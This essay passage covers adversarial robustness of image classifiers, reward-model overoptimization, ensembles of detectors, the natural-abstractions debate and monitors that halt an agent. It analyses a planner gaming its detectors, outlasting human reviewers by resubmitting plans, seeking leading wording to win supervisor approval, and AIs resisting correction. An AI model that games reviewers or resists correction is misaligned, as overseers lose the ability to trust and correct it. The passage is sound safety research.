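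Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Color values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by at most 8. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled photographs and add a little random noise to each.
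2. Calculate, for every color value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss, and pull back any value that is now more than 8 from where it started.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives the altered photographs their original labels, while staying accurate on the unaltered ones.

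Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, and the allowed range is 16 wide, so the attack can push any value to either end. With the attack, each round takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

An attacker could add 5.9 to the score of the earlier detector, which has 150,528 small weights, by changing every input by 1/255. Suppose another detector gets the same 5.9 points from a single conspicuous brightness difference of 0.5, with a weight of 11.8. The same attack changes its score by only 11.8/255, or about 0.05. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training favors the second detector.

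### Recognizable pictures from a maximized score

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran gradient ascent on the category scores of adversarially trained classifiers. This kind of search tends to produce static with ordinary classifiers, but with theirs it produced varied and fairly realistic pictures of the category, although nobody had trained the networks to generate images. Only the detector had changed, so whether the maximum looks strange depends on the detector as well as on the search.

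The search had help from a mild typicality constraint. It started from blurry images with the typical colors of the category and could move at most a distance of 40 from them (the square root of the summed squared changes, with colors on a scale from 0 to 1). But adversarial training had protected the ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, only up to a distance of 3. The classifier therefore worked well at least 13 times farther out than its training covered.

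In another experiment, with nine broad categories, the search started from a photograph of something outside the target category and could move up to a distance of 300 from it. Two images of random noise are typically about 158 apart, so this limit hardly restricted the search. The resulting images still resembled the target category.

The ImageNet classifier classified only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly. Engineers who chose a detector by its accuracy on familiar examples would have rejected it in favor of one whose highest-scoring input was a much worse example of the concept.

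Santurkar and colleagues also compared their pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and two measures gave opposite results. Their pictures did better on the Inception Score (259 to 233), which depends on how confidently another classifier labels the pictures and how varied the labels are. They did much worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often raise the confidence of other networks too. This accounts for part of their high Inception Score, since that score also relies on a learned classifier.

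Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the detector has learned the right concept. One classifier, adversarially trained to distinguish horses from zebras, apparently associated horses with blue sky, so attempts to turn images of zebras into images of horses went wrong. Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns, but not from using obvious ones like a blue sky. A robust detector for human flourishing might likewise respond most strongly to sunny streets. Santurkar and colleagues expect richer training data to prevent such mistakes, since a network can ignore the animal only if the background predicts the label.

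A robust detector can be combined with a constraint on the search. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used classifiers to steer an image generator that already produced natural-looking pictures. Steering with a robust classifier gave better pictures than steering with an ordinary one.

Salvatore and colleagues got less encouraging results when they searched from pure noise. Even with their most robust classifier, the searches produced recognizable pictures for only a few categories, and with one that classified 43% of attacked photographs correctly, they produced none. Each search stopped once the network's confidence reached 90%, which is higher than the roughly 60% to 70% confidence that robust networks have on test photographs they classify correctly. Even the most robust network they tested therefore scores many noisy images higher than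 a typical photograph, and a maximizer with free control of the pixels would choose the noise.

### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. In April 2026 it listed these results for CIFAR-10, with the attacker again limited to changes of 8:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on attacked photographs |
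|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the list, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best network, and its record had stood for about two years. A modified version reached 75.28% against the standard attacks but fell to 73.10% when researchers adapted an attack to it. All such figures are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them.

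Robust classifiers still lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on them than normally trained networks of the same design. On ImageNet, robust classifiers got 50% to 84% of ordinary photographs right, compared with about 94% for a normally trained model. Under attack they got 26% to 64% right, even though the attacker could change each pixel value by only 4.

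Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data would help. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic photographs and fitted the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of photographs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but *E* remains. With perfectly realistic synthetic photographs, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. To match people, current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the record network took.

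*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* studies attacks that don't use the network's gradient, such as masks and style changes. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on much larger ones.

The predicted ceiling of 90% may be due more to the attacks than to the networks. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have recognized every photograph the network got right, their average accuracy would have been 90.46% overall. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged that 727 of the attacked photographs no longer clearly matched their labels. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people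 chose the same wrong category.

In those cases, the attacker had more or less turned the horse into something else, and the network's answer was arguably correct. Designers would want a planner's detector to behave like this, so that the planner can raise the score only by changing the thing itself. The study was small, though, and the attacks targeted the network, not the people.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to futures than to photographs. In each round, the altered photograph keeps its old label because a small change shouldn't turn a horse into a deer. The *Sims* future isn't a small change to any labeled scene, so engineers would have to think of it, or have a program find it, and then recognize that it is bad. The best reason for optimism is that Santurkar's classifiers behaved well far outside the range of their training, but nobody has shown the same for a detector of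 an abstract concept.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

Engineers can also train several detectors and give each option the lowest of their scores. An option then gets a falsely high score only if every detector overrates it.

Suppose each detector gives one strange option in a thousand an extra 20 points, and a planner considers a million strange options. The table shows how many of these options every detector overrates, on average. In the last column, a tenth of each detector's errors are common to all the detectors.

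| Number of detectors | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100 |

A third detector makes a misleading option very unlikely if the detectors' errors are independent. If they share some errors, a third, fourth or fifth detector is almost useless. Averaging the detectors' scores protects less than taking the minimum, because an option that one of three detectors overrates by 20 points still gains 6.7 points in the average.

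If three detectors have independent normal errors, the lowest of their scores averages 0.85 standard deviations below the true value. This bias is the same size as the optimizer's curse for three alternatives, but in the opposite direction. It is harmless if it lowers every option's score equally. But detectors tend to disagree most about unfamiliar options, so taking the lowest score also penalizes good new ideas.

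In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in the kind of experiment Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used. They scored each answer by either the ensemble's lowest score or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-*n*, both rules practically eliminated overoptimization and improved the final result by up to 70%. For reinforcement learning, both rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without making the chatbot worse. These results cover only the amount of search they tested.

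Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found clearer limits in the same year. Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary answers could give very different scores once a chatbot had been optimized against one of them. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from general text.) But some exploits worked on every member. For example, the chatbot learned to format its answers as lists, because all the reward models had learned from the same human preferences to score lists highly.

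More varied detectors would need different training data as well as different random starting points. For human flourishing, one detector might learn from videos, another from diaries and a third from medical records. They could still share an error if all three sources come from people alive today.

Alexander Bukharin and colleagues (2025) combined ensembles with adversarial training. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly, then taught the first reward model to rank those answers below normal ones. Chatbots trained on the improved reward model were less prone to exploit it. Like VICE, the method trains on examples the optimizer finds, and it needs no human labels. But it misses errors that the reward models share, because an answer that both overrate is never used as an example.

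The attacker used in training must also be about as good as the planner that will later use the detector. Turner doubts that anyone will train a grader that withstands such a planner. After a decade of work on CIFAR-10, the best detector still fails on more than a quarter of attacked photographs, so the progress there doesn't refute him.

### Whether better world models bring better concepts

A more capable AI might have better concepts without special training. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that many concepts are natural abstractions, summaries of the world that very different learners would arrive at. He thinks an abstraction is natural because the same information is present in many places. If someone measures bright light outside their house, they can be confident that it is also bright outside their office. "Daytime" names what these measurements have in common,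 and the concept is useful to any learner that predicts them well.

In his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*, Wentworth applied this to human values. If values, or something close to them, are a natural abstraction, then a system trained only to predict the world will form a concept of them. A modest number of labels might then pick out that concept, even if some are wrong, because the concept would be simpler than a rule that reproduces every labeling mistake. He estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would lead to aligned AI in this way.

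If he is right, the detector's maximum might be much less strange than an image classifier's. Byrnes calls human flourishing a fuzzy bundle of associations, whereas a natural abstraction would have a definite structure that continues beyond the training examples.

Byrnes raised his doubts with Wentworth in an online discussion. A powerful AI will think of things that don't exist yet, and to judge a plan, it has to judge the future the plan would create. Engineers therefore need a concept that they could pick out in any future the AI might bring about, not just one that is well defined in today's world.

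Wentworth expected new concepts to be of the same kind as old ones. For example, someone from an isolated desert tribe may never have heard of snow but could understand it on seeing it. Byrnes replied with the example of an em, a digital emulation of a human mind. If asked for permission to create ems, he would need to decide whether he cared about their well-being. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts made him feel that he cared. He thought an AI with human-like innate drives could extend human values in this way, but such an AI would already have what his other approach, based on social instincts, aims for.

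Wentworth answered that the AI need only model how people would reason about ems, and that it shouldn't copy human reasoning entirely, since people also make mistakes that have nothing to do with their values. For example, they might ask for a cheap fusion generator without considering whether its design would help someone build a bomb. He weakly expected that whatever generates human values can be separated from the rest of human thought. Byrnes doubted this, because deciding whether to care about ems seemed to him the same sort of mental activity as making sense of any confusing topic. If the two can't be separated, a detector that extends human values correctly would have to be almost a complete human mind. Wentworth and Byrnes didn't resolve the disagreement.

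Another participant suggested forcing the AI to describe the world as objects in three-dimensional space. Engineers could then refer to people directly, so the AI wouldn't confuse happy people with pictures of happy people. The participant conceded that such an AI probably wouldn't count emulated human minds as people unless someone programmed it to. Byrnes objected that honesty, or even daytime, is hard to define in terms of objects in space.

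Human-like representations may not make a detector robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 vision models on 105 benchmarks, including measures of how closely each model's activity matches that of brains and how closely its behavior matches that of people. Overall, these measures of similarity to humans were only weakly correlated with resistance to adversarial attacks. A future AI might form a better concept of flourishing than today's models could, but even if it matched the human concept in ordinary situations, that wouldn't show it is safe to maximize.

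A more capable AI is also likely to consider more plans. If a detector badly overrates one plan in a million and the planner considers 10,000 plans, the chance that it comes across an overrated one is about 1%. If the next version's detector is 100 times as reliable but its planner considers 1,000 times as many plans, the chance rises to about 10%. The risk grows whenever the number of plans increases faster than the detector's reliability. In the reward-model experiments, larger chatbots didn't overoptimize sooner than smaller ones, so greater ability doesn't always lead to more exploitation. But those chatbots were not trying to invent plans that nobody had thought of.

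### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded Aligned AI to work on the problem, doesn't expect the first version of a concept to cover every case. He calls his approach concept extrapolation. When an AI meets new situations where features that used to occur together no longer do, it should work out which of them the concept was about.

In one of the company's test sets, every smiling face has the word "happy" printed on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". A classifier can label all of them correctly by looking at the mouth or by reading the word. Unlabeled pictures in which the expression and the word don't match reveal the ambiguity. A program can then train one classifier that follows the expression and one that follows the word, and ask a person which was intended. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn published a similar method in 2022 that trains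 several classifiers to agree on the labeled data and disagree on the unlabeled data, then uses a few more labels to choose among them.

This can take few questions. In Yudkowsky's guessing game, four rules fit the same examples. Asking a person about the number 9 eliminates two of them, and a second question, about either 7 or 9⁹⁹⁹, identifies the right one. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to pick one from about 1,000.

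The questions help only if the intended concept is among the candidates. The program also needs cases where the candidates disagree, and for human flourishing, many of those cases are in futures no one has seen. People may also not have an answer. Byrnes points out that nothing in the world determines what "human flourishing" would mean in a future of human-computer hybrids and superintelligent octopuses. Armstrong is more optimistic, but in that situation a person's answer would partly create the concept rather than reveal it.

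### A monitor that stops the agent

Byrnes considers two ways to have people settle such cases. In the first, a simple program checks for signs of an edge case. When it detects one, it shuts down the agent and prints the agent's network activity. Programmers then work out what the agent was thinking about and assign that thought a valence.

An agent that asks people when the detector is unsure can carry out many ordinary plans that it would otherwise drop. If each step of an ordinary 500-step plan has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that drops every doubtful plan would almost always drop it, but one that can ask would finish it after about five questions. The answers would also become new training data for the detector.

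Byrnes thinks this version is unrealistic, mainly because interpretability tools probably won't be good enough. People can judge a picture that confuses an image classifier by looking at it, but an agent's thought may consist of billions of numbers that they can't interpret.

The monitor would also miss errors that the detector makes confidently. To catch those, engineers could have people review the plan the agent is about to carry out, however certain the detector is. In the robot-arm experiment, the user similarly answered questions about the highest-rated pictures.

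People would then be one more imperfect detector for the planner to search against. Suppose reviewers reject 99% of disastrous plans, and the planner responds to each rejection by submitting its next-best plan. If its top 100 plans are all disastrous, the chance that the reviewers accept one of them is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The reviewers would do much better to treat the first few rejections as proof that the detector is broken and stop the search.

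### An agent that wants to ask

In Byrnes's second version, the agent itself wants to ask. People who sincerely try to help someone don't need an alarm to remind them to check what that person meant. An agent with the same attitude could use all its intelligence to recognize unclear cases and explain them in words people understand. It could also learn when people want to be consulted and when they find it annoying.

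But "ask when unsure" is then a learned concept too, with its own edge cases, so asking protects people from a badly extrapolated concept only if the agent extrapolates this one well. Byrnes wonders what the agent would do if its supervisor were drunk, confused or dead, and whether it would count a leading question as asking. A planner that maximizes how well its plans match "my supervisor has approved this" could look for the wording most likely to get a yes.

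Teaching the concept is also difficult. Byrnes notes that labeled videos show other people asking questions, so an agent that learns from them might come to want people to consult one another without wanting to consult anyone itself. He calls this the first-person problem. It matters a great deal for concepts such as deception. It is good for an AI to dislike being deceptive itself, but one that dislikes it when people are deceptive might try to stop them. Engineers could label the AI's own actions instead, but those actions might be dangerous, and the labels would not distinguish lying from getting caught.

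Paul Christiano has argued that small errors in an AI's motivation to be helpful would correct themselves, because an AI that wants to be helpful would also want to fix its preferences in whatever way people would like. He concludes that a range of imperfect starting points would lead to acceptable results. Yudkowsky is strongly pessimistic, because he expects powerful AIs to care about outcomes in a way that conflicts with accepting correction.

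Byrnes rejects both arguments. He disagrees with Yudkowsky because he thinks an agent could care about outcomes and also about being helpful. He disagrees with Christiano because he thinks some errors would undermine correction, such as the agent having a wrong idea of what it means for people to want something, or being less inclined to monitor itself. An agent with such an error might ask sincerely, misunderstand the answer and see nothing to fix. Byrnes is unsure how this would turn out but leans toward pessimism.
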